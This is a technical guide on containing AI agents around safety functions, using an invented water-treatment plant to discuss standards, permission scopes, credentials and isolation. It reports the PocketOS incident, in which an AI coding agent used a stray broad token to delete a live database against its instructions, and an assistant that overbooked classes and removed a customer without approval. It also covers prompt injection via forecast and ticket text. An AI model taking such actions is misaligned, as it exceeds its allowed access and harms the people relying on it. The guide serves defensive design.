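The guideline treats this as a separate class of fault, in which safety-related data pass through software that has no ASIL and could corrupt them. One of its remedies is a plausibility check, which compares a value with other sources or with earlier values from the same source. ZVEI recommends such a check for a single, sporadic fault. A comparison with earlier values can miss a slow fault. If a chlorine reading drifted down by 1% a day, each value would be close to the last, but after 30 days the reading would be 26% too low. The water would then contain about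 35% more chlorine than the value the protection used.

An independent sensor would reveal the drift, but a plant with a sensor good enough to check the records could use that sensor for the protection directly. Checking a tool's data makes most sense where the tool provides something the plant cannot measure itself, such as tomorrow's weather.

### Splitting a requirement between redundant elements

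Engineers who cannot get a single element with the required ASIL can sometimes combine two elements with lower ASILs. ISO 26262 calls this decomposition and covers it in part 9, clause 5. The engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones, assign them to independent elements, and make sure that either element can satisfy the original requirement alone. For example, an ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements.

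According to The 61508 Association, IEC 61508 similarly lets designers use a software element whose systematic capability is below the function's SIL if they combine it with other elements to reach that SIL. IEC 61508-2 limits the gain to one level, so two sufficiently independent elements with systematic capability 1 can support a SIL 2 function.

Neither standard lets an ordinary external tool contribute much. Under IEC 61508, a tool with no demonstrated systematic capability adds nothing to the combination. ISO 26262 does allow a split in which one element has no ASIL, but the other must then meet the full original level by itself. A cross-check against a weather service may be useful in practice, but it does not count towards SIL 2 for the plant.

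The gain also depends on the elements being independent. Suppose two chlorine monitors each fail to act in 1% of emergencies. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 0.01% of emergencies. If instead one in ten of each monitor's failures had a cause that affected both, such as a faulty batch of calibration fluid, both would fail in about 0.11%, or 11 times as often. Two forecast companies that use the same satellite data could also fail together.

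### When the AI component cannot meet the level

Like the tool's developers, the AI component's developers cannot show that their product, a trained model, meets SIL 2. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), explains that the methods for building AI differ greatly from those that conventional safety standards recommend. Developers therefore cannot show that AI complies with established good practice, and they need other arguments for its safety.

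ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, provides a way to decide how much such an argument has to prove. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report without changes. It classifies each use of AI by its effect on safety, from A1 to D. The examples in the table are from the invented water plant:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible use at the plant |
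|---|---|---|
| A1 | part of the safety-related system, and can decide automatically | AI shuts off the chlorine to prevent an overdose |
| A2 | part of that system, but cannot decide automatically | AI looks for faults in the protection's sensors |
| B1 | used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | AI helps write the code that limits the dose |
| B2 | used only in development, for a function that cannot | AI helps design an alarm display for operators |
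| C | outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | AI chooses doses, and bad choices make the protection act more often |
| D | no effect on the safety function, because of segregation and control of the AI's behaviour | AI writes monthly reports on a separate computer |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes by how well existing methods can show that it has the required properties. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only part of what is needed, but developers can identify additional methods for the rest. No known methods are sufficient for Class III. One component can contain technology from several classes. For example, the libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

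When both classifications are combined, Class III technology has no accepted route at any level from A1 to C. At Level D, existing methods are enough for all three classes because they apply to the separation, not the model. If the makers of a component built around a language model cannot argue for Class II, the plant has to keep the component at Level D.

The water plant's component appears to be at Level C, because the technical report's example of Level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The effect can be large for protection that acts only in emergencies. In Lundteigen's example, one demand a year led to a hazardous event about once in 200 years. If an AI component's poor choices caused ten demands a year, the same protection would allow a hazardous event about once every 20 years.

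The plant's engineers treated overdose protection as a continuous function, so its failure target doesn't assume that the AI component usually chooses well. The hazard rate stays the same even if the component requests too much chlorine every hour. With separate sensors and a limit that the component cannot change, the engineers could argue for Level D. An assessor might still insist on Level C because bad doses would trigger the protection more often, and the technical report doesn't settle the point.

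The argument also covers only overdose. SR-1 does not stop the component from setting too weak a dose (H-2). If nothing else prevented that, the component itself would be the safety measure, at Level A1. The engineers therefore add another requirement, which will need an integrity level of its own:

- SR-3: The dosing controls must not apply a dose below the minimum for the incoming water, as measured by their own sensors.

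The technical report allows models to learn during operation only at Level D. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's nuclear regulator, explains that engineers would have to show that every possible change in the system's behaviour was safe, which is likely to be infeasible in most cases. Adelard recommends analysing the whole system around the AI before the AI component itself. It also expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models. A tool with no AI function could therefore still raise the questions that belong to Levels B1 and B2.

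### Standards for AI in late 2026

As of October 2026, no finished cross-industry standard sets requirements for AI in safety functions. ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers information and examples but no requirements. BSI, the British standards body, said in a proposal for a successor that existing general standards do not fully address safety-critical AI, which makes such AI hard for industries to adopt.

The planned successor is ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project record, part 1 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and for AI used in development. The second case matches the water plant. Engineers are to use the document together with existing functional safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508. Part 3 will contain worked examples. The comment period for its committee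 draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

Road vehicles already have their own AI safety document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in 2024. It explains how ISO 26262 applies to AI systems and adds a safety life cycle for AI. In July 2024, ISO also marked part 9 of ISO 26262 for revision. That part dates from December 2018 and contains the rules on coexistence and decomposition.

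The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 remains in force. The IEC lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date of the final vote on the third edition of the software part, and The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. The draft has a separate annex on data-driven systems, but the annex is only guidance. The draft also leaves security largely to other standards, and the series sets no requirements for malicious action beyond the hazard analysis. A plant that complied with the new edition would still need separate measures against prompt injection.

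### Uses that should exclude agents

Some uses may be too dangerous for an agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and makes its own tool calls. Doshi and colleagues allow for this possibility, and the US and Australian guidance on industrial control comes close to doing so. ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI. The IET recommends a precautionary approach, rather than a ban, where the consequences can be severe and there is uncertainty.

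Complexity is a practical reason for exclusion. The IET warns that AI makes a system more complex, which can reduce its integrity, especially when engineers have to change it later. The water plant also needs a conventional fallback controller that can dose safely by itself. The operator should therefore ask whether the AI component improves on that controller enough to justify the extra connections.

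The case for allowing agents is that they may also prevent harm. Adelard sees potential for AI in nuclear plants to analyse large amounts of data for preventive maintenance and to help operators recover from faults. A plant that excluded AI entirely would give up those benefits, although AI could provide many of them by advising people, without any power to act.

Whether the AI carries the safety function depends largely on whether something simpler can recognise a dangerous action. At the water plant, a controller can compare the dose with a limit. But if an AI system chooses drugs for hospital patients, the wrong drug at a normal dose could kill, and no fixed limit would catch it. Recognising the mistake takes much the same medical judgement as choosing the drug, so the AI system carries the safety function whether or not its makers call it safety-related. If they cannot show that it meets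 the required level, the sound decision is to use it only to advise a clinician, or not at all.

### A decision procedure

For each tool in the interface inventory, engineers can work through the following steps:

1. Decide whether the task should involve an agent. If only the AI can tell a safe action from a dangerous one, and it cannot meet the required level, do not let it act.
2. Ask what each safety function needs from the tool, including data, timing, power and staff. If it needs nothing, go to step 5.
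3. Try to remove the dependence, for example by giving the safety function its own sensor.
4. If the dependence has to stay, raise the tool to the required level, or combine it with independent elements that make up the difference. If neither is possible, redesign the function or leave the tool out.
5. Contain the tool. Show that it cannot interfere with the safety function, and build whatever separates them to the function's own level.

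Removing the protection's dependence on the tool comes before raising the tool to the stricter standard because the result lasts. If the protection has its own sensor, a new version of someone else's software does not affect that sensor.

The water plant passes step 1 because the dosing controls can enforce SR-1 to SR-3 without the AI component. For the four tools, the engineers reach these decisions:

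| Tool | Decision | What the engineers have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Plant data records | remove the dependence, then contain | the protection has its own sensors for chlorine and incoming water |
| Water-quality forecast | contain | no forecast can move the dose outside the limits |
| Set-point service | contain, or raise if it shares hardware with the protection | the service can request a dose but cannot change the limits |
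| Ticket system | contain | no ticket can disable the protection's sensors unnoticed |

The SIL 2 requirement covers the dosing controls, their sensors and the equipment that shuts off the chlorine. The engineers also have to check whether a single cause could make both the new sensors and the ordinary ones fail. For example, if staff calibrate the protection sensor and the ordinary one with the same faulty fluid, both will read low, even if they have separate cables.

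The set-point service is the only tool the plant could realistically bring up to the stricter standard, because its supplier also makes the dosing controls and may already work to IEC 61508. If the service runs on the same processor as the dose limit, the highest-level rule applies, and the supplier must either separate the two programs or build both to SIL 2. If it runs elsewhere, the dosing controls can treat it as an unreliable channel and check each message on arrival.

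The protection depends on the ticket system through the people who act on tickets. For example, a ticket can send a technician to remove the chlorine sensor the protection relies on. An analysis of software alone would miss this dependence because the protection takes no data from the ticket system. The dosing controls must therefore treat a missing sensor as a fault and switch dosing to the conventional controller, and the plant must require a person's approval before anyone works on the protection's equipment.

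## Limiting what the AI component may do with each tool

The water plant's engineers can start by limiting what the AI component is allowed to do with each of the four external tools. If the component lacks permission to delete plant records, nobody has to judge whether a particular deletion is safe. Security engineers call this least privilege, meaning that a program gets only the access its task requires.

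*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes the usual default, in which an AI agent acts as a single principal (one identity that holds access rights) with full access to every connected tool and all the data. The agent can call any tool at any time, even when an attacker has taken control of it through text in its input.

### What a permission scope contains

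A permission scope is the fixed set of tools, operations, argument ranges and rates that the AI component may ever use. Engineers write it before operation starts, and they also decide how long each permission lasts and who grants it. For the set-point service, the plant's engineers might decide:

- **Tool:** this service only, and no other route to the dosing controls
- **Operation:** request a dose, but never change a limit or silence an alarm
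- **Arguments:** doses from 1.0 to 2.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre (mg/L)
- **Rate:** a total change of at most 0.1 mg/L in any 15 minutes
- **Duration:** one hour, after which the permission lapses
- **Authority:** the operator on duty, who can renew or withdraw it

The limits are fixed, but software has to check them at every call. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, gives a hypothetical example of a customer-support agent that receives broad access at start-up and keeps relying on that first decision to grant access. An attacker who breaks into a connected scheduling program can then reach account functions that should require a new check for each request.

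The agencies also advise organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They do recommend giving agents extra rights for a subtask and removing them when it ends, which is compatible with a fixed scope if the extra rights stay inside it. Automatic changes to the scope itself should only narrow it. If the plant's software wrongly withdrew the right to set doses, set-points would stop arriving and the conventional controller would take over under SR-2, but wrongly adding a right would not trigger this fallback.

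### The PocketOS deletion

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* reports that on 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes, when it found a credential that did not match and tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume.

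To do so, the agent looked for an API token, a string of characters that gives any program holding it access to an online service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. The agent sent one request, which deleted the live data and the ordinary backups within nine seconds. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy, while rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data, as Crane announced on 27 April in a post that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reproduces.

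The agent's instructions already included a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advisory and that the token system and the service should enforce the limits. The sequence of events supports this conclusion. The agent's written admission that it broke its rules is much weaker evidence, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what caused the action.

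Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that nobody could limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, though he concedes that the set-up process did not make this obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would presumably have prevented the deletion. But a token for managing the live site's domains may need access to the live environment, and the only finer permissions Abdelwahab describes are for third-party apps. Crane's complaint about operations therefore still has merit, since permission to change a domain name should not include permission to delete a database.

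Railway has since changed its API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, during which customers can undo it. This protects data even when a token's permissions are too broad. The water plant has no equivalent safeguard, because it cannot recall water after people drink it.

### Identities and credentials

Railway's service treated the agent's request like one from any automated script, because the token identified an account and not the program using it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The organisation keeps a register of approved agents and their roles, and its services refuse any agent or key not on it. If the plant follows this advice, the operators can see which program changed a dose and can cut off the AI component without locking out the staff.

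A separate identity does not help if the agent can pick up someone else's credential. NIST, the US standards institute, discussed this problem in an August 2026 blog post and noted that many of the weaknesses have affected identity systems for decades. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of the post, reports a warning that agents may find unsecured credentials and use them to extend their access. An agent did this at PocketOS in April 2026.

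NIST recommends credentials that last only as long as the agent's task. A one-hour token that leaks into a log file is useless to anyone who reads the file the next day. NIST also points to DPoP, which ties a token to a secret key so that a thief needs both. DPoP does little if the key is stored beside the token. Neither measure narrows what a valid token allows. Expiry might have disabled the old token at PocketOS, but a new one would have stayed valid for much longer than the nine seconds involved.

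A credential is safest when the AI component never holds it. If the forecast company issues only subscription keys that last a year, for example, the plant can keep its key in a small separate program that requests forecasts and returns them to the component.

Authorisation under MCP can follow the same principles. With Railway's own MCP server, users log in through a browser and choose which workspaces and projects the client may reach. The client then receives short-lived tokens, which don't have to be stored in a file. According to Abdelwahab, the server offers only predefined tools. These can still do harm, and an agent that can also run commands may find an old token and bypass MCP. The PocketOS agent called Railway's API directly. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in concluding that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

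MCP also has a feature called elicitation for requesting more information from the user during a task. According to @IT, NIST warns that attackers could impersonate the agent or the user if developers used elicitation to collect passwords. MCP's documentation tells developers not to request sensitive information this way.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with broad permissions that does something for someone who lacks permission to do it themselves. In one scenario from the joint guidance, a company gives an agent write access to all the files on its computers so that the agent can install security updates. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, because its own permissions allow it to and nothing checks the permissions of the person who asked.

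The usual remedy is delegated authority, in which each request carries the identity of the person behind it and the service allows only actions that both the person and the agent are permitted to take. NIST's August post mentions two standards that could help. Rich Authorization Requests let a program ask for a specific permission, such as one payment of a stated amount, instead of general access to an account. Transaction Tokens carry details of the original authorisation along a chain of calls, so the last service in the chain can check them.

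Suppose a maintenance technician at the water plant, who has no authority over dosing, replies to a ticket with "please raise the chlorine to 2.4". If the component's request to the set-point service carried only the technician's authority, the service would refuse it. But the component's software may be unable to trace the request to the technician, because the model received the reply together with measurements, a forecast and its standing instructions, and no reliable record shows which of these inputs led to the new dose.

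The forecast raises a harder problem because the component routinely adjusts the dose on the operator's authority, without a request from a user. If an attacker plants text in the forecast and the model follows it, the resulting request carries the operator's authority and passes a delegation check. Limits on the dose still apply because they do not depend on who influenced the request.

The PocketOS failure was different because nobody was using the agent to exceed their own rights. Crane's company was entitled to delete its own volumes, so a check on the rights of the person behind the request would probably have approved the deletion. The agent should have had a token with narrower permissions, or no access to a token at all.

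### Rules enforced outside the model

Software can enforce a permission scope by intercepting tool calls and comparing them with written rules. *Progent* (2025) presents one such system, which developers can wrap around individual tools or run as a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its language model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes Progent's rule language, which builds on JSON Schema, a standard format for specifying what structured data may contain. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions and can specify a fallback for blocked calls.

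A rule for the plant could allow dose requests between 1.0 and 2.5 mg/L and forbid every other operation on the set-point service. Ordinary code applies fixed rules, so the wording of a forecast cannot change the decision. To enforce the rate limit, the software must also store earlier dose changes, because a single call's arguments do not show how far the dose has already moved.

Rules are harder to write for general-purpose assistants because the tools they need vary with each request. *Progent* therefore also offers a version in which a language model drafts the rules from the user's query. After a tool call, a model checks whether the result calls for new rules and, if so, updates them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* points out that a tool result containing hostile instructions could cause the model to loosen the rules. An attacker would have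 to defeat two separate prompts, but both depend on a language model detecting malicious text. *Progent* also covers only tool calls, so it does not stop an attack that aims to change what the agent writes to its user.

The water plant can avoid the weakness because its component does the same job every day, so engineers can write the rules once and leave automatic updates switched off.

Other researchers try to make the agent itself prefer lower privileges. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies agents that choose a more powerful tool than the task needs. One of its remedies is to instruct the agent to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry at the same privilege level before moving up. The other is further training, first on examples and then through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This training is meant to make the agent tolerate temporary failures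 and use higher privileges only as a last resort.

Such training could reduce the number of calls the enforcing software has to refuse. It changes which permitted tools the agent tends to choose, but it does not remove any of them. The PocketOS agent also had instructions that should have stopped it, so a safety argument should count only limits that hold when the model ignores its instructions.

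### Official guidance in 2026

The six agencies behind *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* published it in spring 2026; the NSA announced it on 30 April. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. Beyond the measures on identity, their recommendations on permissions include:

- limiting rights to the exact resources, operations and times that a task needs
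- issuing credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use
- keeping an approved list of tools and versions
- limiting how much of a system's resources an agent can use
- having designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval

The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out using them to choose the chlorine dose for a town's drinking water. It supports its recommendations with constructed scenarios rather than measurements, so it offers little help in deciding which controls matter most.

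NIST followed on 27 October with ten principles for managing the identities of agents, which Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published with colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE. NIST now calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), the term a September executive order requires of US federal agencies. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises what the tenets require together:

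- Each agent has its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What the agent is permitted to do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- A record of its actions reveals any tampering, and the agent cannot alter it.

NIST intends the tenets to work together. For example, stopping a confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions. A decision is deterministic if the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. A second language model that approves or refuses tool calls would not reliably meet this condition.

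The tenets grew out of a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 responses. NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide, and acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. Buyers should therefore question any product that claims to satisfy all ten. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project also leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it covers the plant's own AI component but not an agent that the forecast company might connect to the plant.

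### Limits on the chlorine dose

The plant's engineers write this permission scope:

| Tool | Operation | Arguments | Rate | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant data records | read | flow, chlorine and water-quality measurements | 60 requests an hour | lasts one day |
| Water-quality forecast | read | the plant's own water source | 4 requests an hour | a separate program holds the yearly key |
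| Set-point service | request a dose | 1.0 to 2.5 mg/L | total change of 0.1 mg/L in any 15 minutes | lasts one hour, until the operator's next check |
| Ticket system | open a ticket | equipment outside the overdose protection | 10 tickets a day | lasts one day |

An operator checks the dose every hour. The component can change the dose by at most 0.1 mg/L every 15 minutes, or 0.4 mg/L between checks. If the dose is 1.5 mg/L at one check, it will be between 1.1 and 1.9 mg/L at the next, regardless of the model's output, the forecast or an attacker's actions. This assumes the equipment enforcing the limit works.

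The rate limit has to apply to "any 15 minutes". A limit of 0.1 mg/L per call would let ten calls in a minute move the dose by 1.0 mg/L. A limit that restarted on the quarter-hour would be better but still too loose. If the operator checked at 10:10 and 11:10, the component could raise the dose at 10:12, 10:15, 10:30, 10:45 and 11:00, a total of 0.5 mg/L. The "any 15 minutes" wording prevents this because the 10:12 and 10:15 changes fall within the same 15 minutes. The limit also has to cover all requests together. If each credential had its own allowance, an attacker with a second credential could move the dose twice as fast.

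If the hourly checks were missed and the component's set-point credential lasted all day, a dose that started at 1.5 mg/L could drift to the 2.5 mg/L maximum in two and a quarter hours. The engineers therefore make the credential expire at each check unless the operator renews it. Once it expires, the component can no longer change the dose, and the conventional controller takes over dosing, as SR-2 requires. The operator should compare the dose with what the water needs, and not just with the last reading, because a series of small increases could each look acceptable while adding up to too high a dose.

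The range and rate limits belong in the dosing controls because the set-point service is one of the tools the engineers are trying to contain. These limits do not replace SR-1, because the range has to allow storm-water doses at all times, whatever the water's condition.

### The cost of a tight scope

A limit that prevents one hazard can contribute to another. If a storm raises the chlorine dose the water needs by 0.6 mg/L, the component must make six changes of 0.1 mg/L, the last of them 75 minutes after the first. Until then, the dose may be too low to kill harmful organisms. The minimum dose under SR-3 protects the water during this period only if the engineers exempt it from the rate limit. The 0.4 mg/L figure therefore applies only to changes that the component requests.

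Tight scopes also make tasks fail, and an agent may respond to a refusal by looking for another way to complete the task. The PocketOS incident began when a credential did not work. An agent may also break a rule that a service has but does not enforce. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes beyond the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not undo the removal.

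People widen scopes too, often for convenience. In another of the joint guidance's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and never reviews the decision. Abdelwahab similarly says that the easiest path through Railway's set-up produced a token with more access than the work required. A test of a permission system should measure both how many attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes, because people would soon abandon a scope that stopped every attack by forbidding everything.

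NIST, like Doshi and colleagues, warns against relying on frequent requests for human approval. Its August post describes an alternative called a "flight plan", a range of actions that people approve in advance. Software stops the agent if it leaves that range.

When the plant's software refuses a call, the engineers can record it and later decide whether the task needed it. If legitimate calls keep being refused, they should treat a wider scope as a design change and repeat the hazard analysis. For example, if storms regularly require an extra 0.6 mg/L within half an hour, raising the rate limit to 0.3 mg/L in any 15 minutes would allow that, but the dose could then drift by 1.2 mg/L between hourly checks. To keep the drift below 0.4 mg/L, an operator would have to check the dose every 15 minutes.

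## Isolating the AI component and its tools from each other

The plant's limits on the chlorine dose work only if the AI component cannot bypass them. If a fault in the set-point service could overwrite the stored maximum dose, or overload the dosing controls so that they could not check it, the permission scope would offer no protection. Isolation prevents such bypasses and also stops the component from reaching systems its owners never meant it to access.

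### Separation in memory, time and communication

Memory separation stops one program from changing another's data. Suppose the set-point service shares a computer with the dose limit, and a fault makes the service write past the end of its own storage, changing the stored maximum from 2.5 to 25 mg/L. The code that checks the limit still works correctly, but it approves a dose ten times too high. To prevent this, the operating system gives each program its own region of memory, and a circuit in the processor blocks access to anything outside it.

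Separation in time guarantees each program its turn on the processor. Without it, a reporting program stuck in an endless loop could stop the overdose protection from running, even though it never accesses the protection's memory.

Separation in communication means that programs exchange data only through channels their designers have defined. If the dosing controls accept both dose requests and maintenance commands over one connection, a faulty set-point service could send the command that silences an alarm. Giving the service a channel that can carry only dose requests prevents this.

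### Partitions and separation kernels

Aircraft makers use all three kinds of separation to run several functions on one computer. ARINC 653, an aviation standard for operating systems, gives each function a partition with a fixed region of memory and fixed slots in a repeating schedule. Suppose the schedule repeats every 100 milliseconds and gives the first 20 to a protection function. A program that never finishes loses the processor when its slot ends, so the protection still starts on time. But the schedule also adds some delay. If a sensor reading changes just after the protection has read it, the protection may not see the change for 100 milliseconds, and may need another 20 to act.

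Partitions exchange data through ports that the designers set up in advance. A queuing port keeps messages in order, while a sampling port holds only the latest message and shows whether it is too old. A sampling port would suit chlorine doses better, because a queue could send the pump a series of outdated requests.

A separation kernel is an operating system core that does little more than keep partitions apart. John Rushby proposed the idea in 1981. Programs on such a kernel should behave as if they ran on separate computers, joined only by the connections their designers chose. Because the kernel is small, it is possible to get strong evidence that it works correctly. The seL4 kernel, which has roughly 10,000 lines of code, can serve as a separation kernel. Researchers have proved mathematically that its code matches its specification, assuming the hardware works correctly.

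### Containers and virtual machines

Developers usually run AI agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain the agent's actions. Many sandboxes are containers. Programs in a container have their own files and network connections but share the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine, so one fault in that core can expose every container. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor divides the hardware among the virtual machines. Escaping software must also get through the hypervisor, which usually offers fewer points to attack.

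| Mechanism | What the separated programs still share | Built to an integrity level? |
|---|---|---|
| ARINC 653 operating system | hardware, partitioning software | yes in certified products, up to level A of DO-178C |
| Separation kernel | hardware, a small kernel | some products, up to the strictest levels |
| Virtual machine | hardware, hypervisor | normally no, though some hypervisors for vehicles have certificates |
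| Container | hardware, the core of a general-purpose operating system | normally no |

A certificate covers particular versions and configurations, so engineers have to check that it matches what they will install.

Whatever separates a tool from a safety function needs that function's integrity level, so an ordinary container cannot be the barrier between the AI component and the overdose protection. Container software also cannot guarantee that a program runs at a given moment, even though it can cap other programs' share of the processor. Containers and virtual machines are still useful for limiting the damage from a compromised agent, provided the safety argument does not rely on them.

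### What shared hardware leaves open

Programs that share hardware can still interfere with each other, even when a certified partition separates them. Modern processors have several cores, which run programs at the same time and usually share memory. A program on one core can slow a safety function on another by using memory heavily, without breaking any access rule. Aviation authorities have separate guidance for multicore processors because of this problem.

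Some faults bypass memory protection. In 2014, researchers showed that repeatedly accessing one row of memory in certain chips could change data in neighbouring rows. Programs on the same computer also share a power supply and a clock, which software cannot separate.

The simplest remedy is to run the AI component and its tools on separate computers. This removes nearly all the routes described so far in this section, and those that remain run mainly through the network. A water plant can easily afford a second computer for the dosing controls. A car or an aircraft has less room for extra computers, which is why those industries put so much work into partitioning.

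### Zones, conduits and one-way links

IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, divides a plant's network into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which are sets of connections between zones. Part 3-2 requires safety-related equipment to have its own zones. If operators cannot separate it from other equipment, they must treat the whole zone as safety-related, much as IEC 61508 applies the highest level to software that its designers cannot show to be independent.

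The series also defines security levels from 1 to 4, which describe how capable an attacker the zone should withstand. They are easy to confuse with SILs, but meeting security level 2 is not evidence that a firewall meets SIL 2.

Where data need to travel in only one direction, operators can use a one-way link, often called a data diode. A typical data diode has a light source on the sending side and only a light detector on the receiving side, so no software fault can make it send data backwards. The receiver cannot request a lost message again, so the sender has to repeat its data at regular intervals. A tool call needs both a request and a result, so a single data diode cannot carry a complete one.

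A one-way link protects the sending side from the receiving side. If the plant data records send measurements to the AI component over such a link, the component cannot alter the records through it. A one-way link that brings in the forecast would stop plant data from leaking to the forecast company, but it would let through text inserted by an attacker as easily as weather data.

Tools that need two-way traffic can sit behind a gateway, a computer through which all the AI component's outside traffic must pass. The gateway allows connections only to destinations on an allowlist and keeps a record. Because a site approved for downloads may also accept uploads, the gateway should restrict operations as well as addresses. It should also run on equipment that the component cannot change, and block all traffic if it fails.

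### The nuclear regulator's rules

Nuclear power has some of the strictest rules on communication between safety equipment and everything else. NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues (HICRc)* (2009), guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that is also known as DI&C-ISG-04, covers communication with a safety division, one of several independent sets of safety equipment in a reactor. The guidance permits two-way communication with non-safety equipment, but under 20 conditions. The most relevant here are:

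- The safety function should not depend on information from outside its division, except where several divisions vote on whether to act.
- The protection against outside influence has to be inside the division, and has to hold whatever goes wrong outside.
- The division should receive only communication that supports its safety function.
- A separate processor should handle messages, and the safety processor should be able to finish its work without them.
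- No message from outside should make the safety processor run a different part of its program.
- A physical disconnection or hardwired interlock should prevent changes to the safety software during operation. Software that performs the disconnection is not acceptable.

The third condition excludes some useful functions. Comparing sensors in different divisions can reveal a faulty one, but the NRC wants that comparison done outside the safety system, because extra functions make the system more complex and so more likely to contain errors. At the water plant, software that compares the protection system's chlorine sensor with the plant data records should likewise run on another computer.

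A language model could not meet the fifth condition because anything in its input can affect its next tool call, whereas a conventional controller can store an incoming number in a fixed place and keep running the same instructions. This is a further reason to keep the model out of the safety function.

The guidance also covers conflicting commands. When safety and non-safety equipment both control a valve, each sends its command to a priority module, which passes on the one with the highest priority. A safety command that moves the valve to its safe state always has the highest priority. The module itself counts as safety equipment, and its designers should test every possible combination of inputs or justify any they leave out. Full testing is practical only for a simple module, because ten on/off inputs have 1,024 combinations and 40 have more than a trillion.

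Some equipment has no single safe state. The NRC gives the example of a valve in a reactor's auxiliary water supply that must be open in some circumstances and closed in others, and it leaves the choice of priority to specialists in the plant's design. Chlorine dosing has the same problem, because shutting off the chlorine prevents an overdose but leaves the water untreated if the shutoff lasts too long. The water plant's priority rule therefore has to include the minimum dose in SR-3 as well as the maximum in SR-1.

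NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls* lists DI&C-ISG-04 as closed because the regulator moved its content into a regulatory guide in July 2023. The February draft of that guide, NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), keeps the condition on messages that redirect the safety processor. It also lists a one-way hardware device as an acceptable way to block unauthorised electronic access. Regulatory guides are not binding, so a nuclear operator can use another method if it can justify the choice.

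### The December 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control

CISA and ASD's ACSC, with seven other agencies, apply similar principles to AI in operational technology. They use the Purdue Model, which arranges a plant's systems in levels, from sensors and pumps at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Operators typically use predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where the language models may work on data exported from the plant.

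The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out, or an intermediary passes them on, so that the AI system never has a standing connection into the control network. Such a connection would give an attacker who took over the AI system a permanent way into the plant. For data that must reach business networks, the agencies recommend one-way transfer and a staging area whose use the operator audits. New connections, including remote access, should go through the plant's existing protective network.

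The guidance also warns that AI systems may respond too slowly for industrial control, and that running them in the cloud can add delay. Operators should set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI, and their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system. The guidance contains no test results, so it cannot show how much each measure reduces risk.

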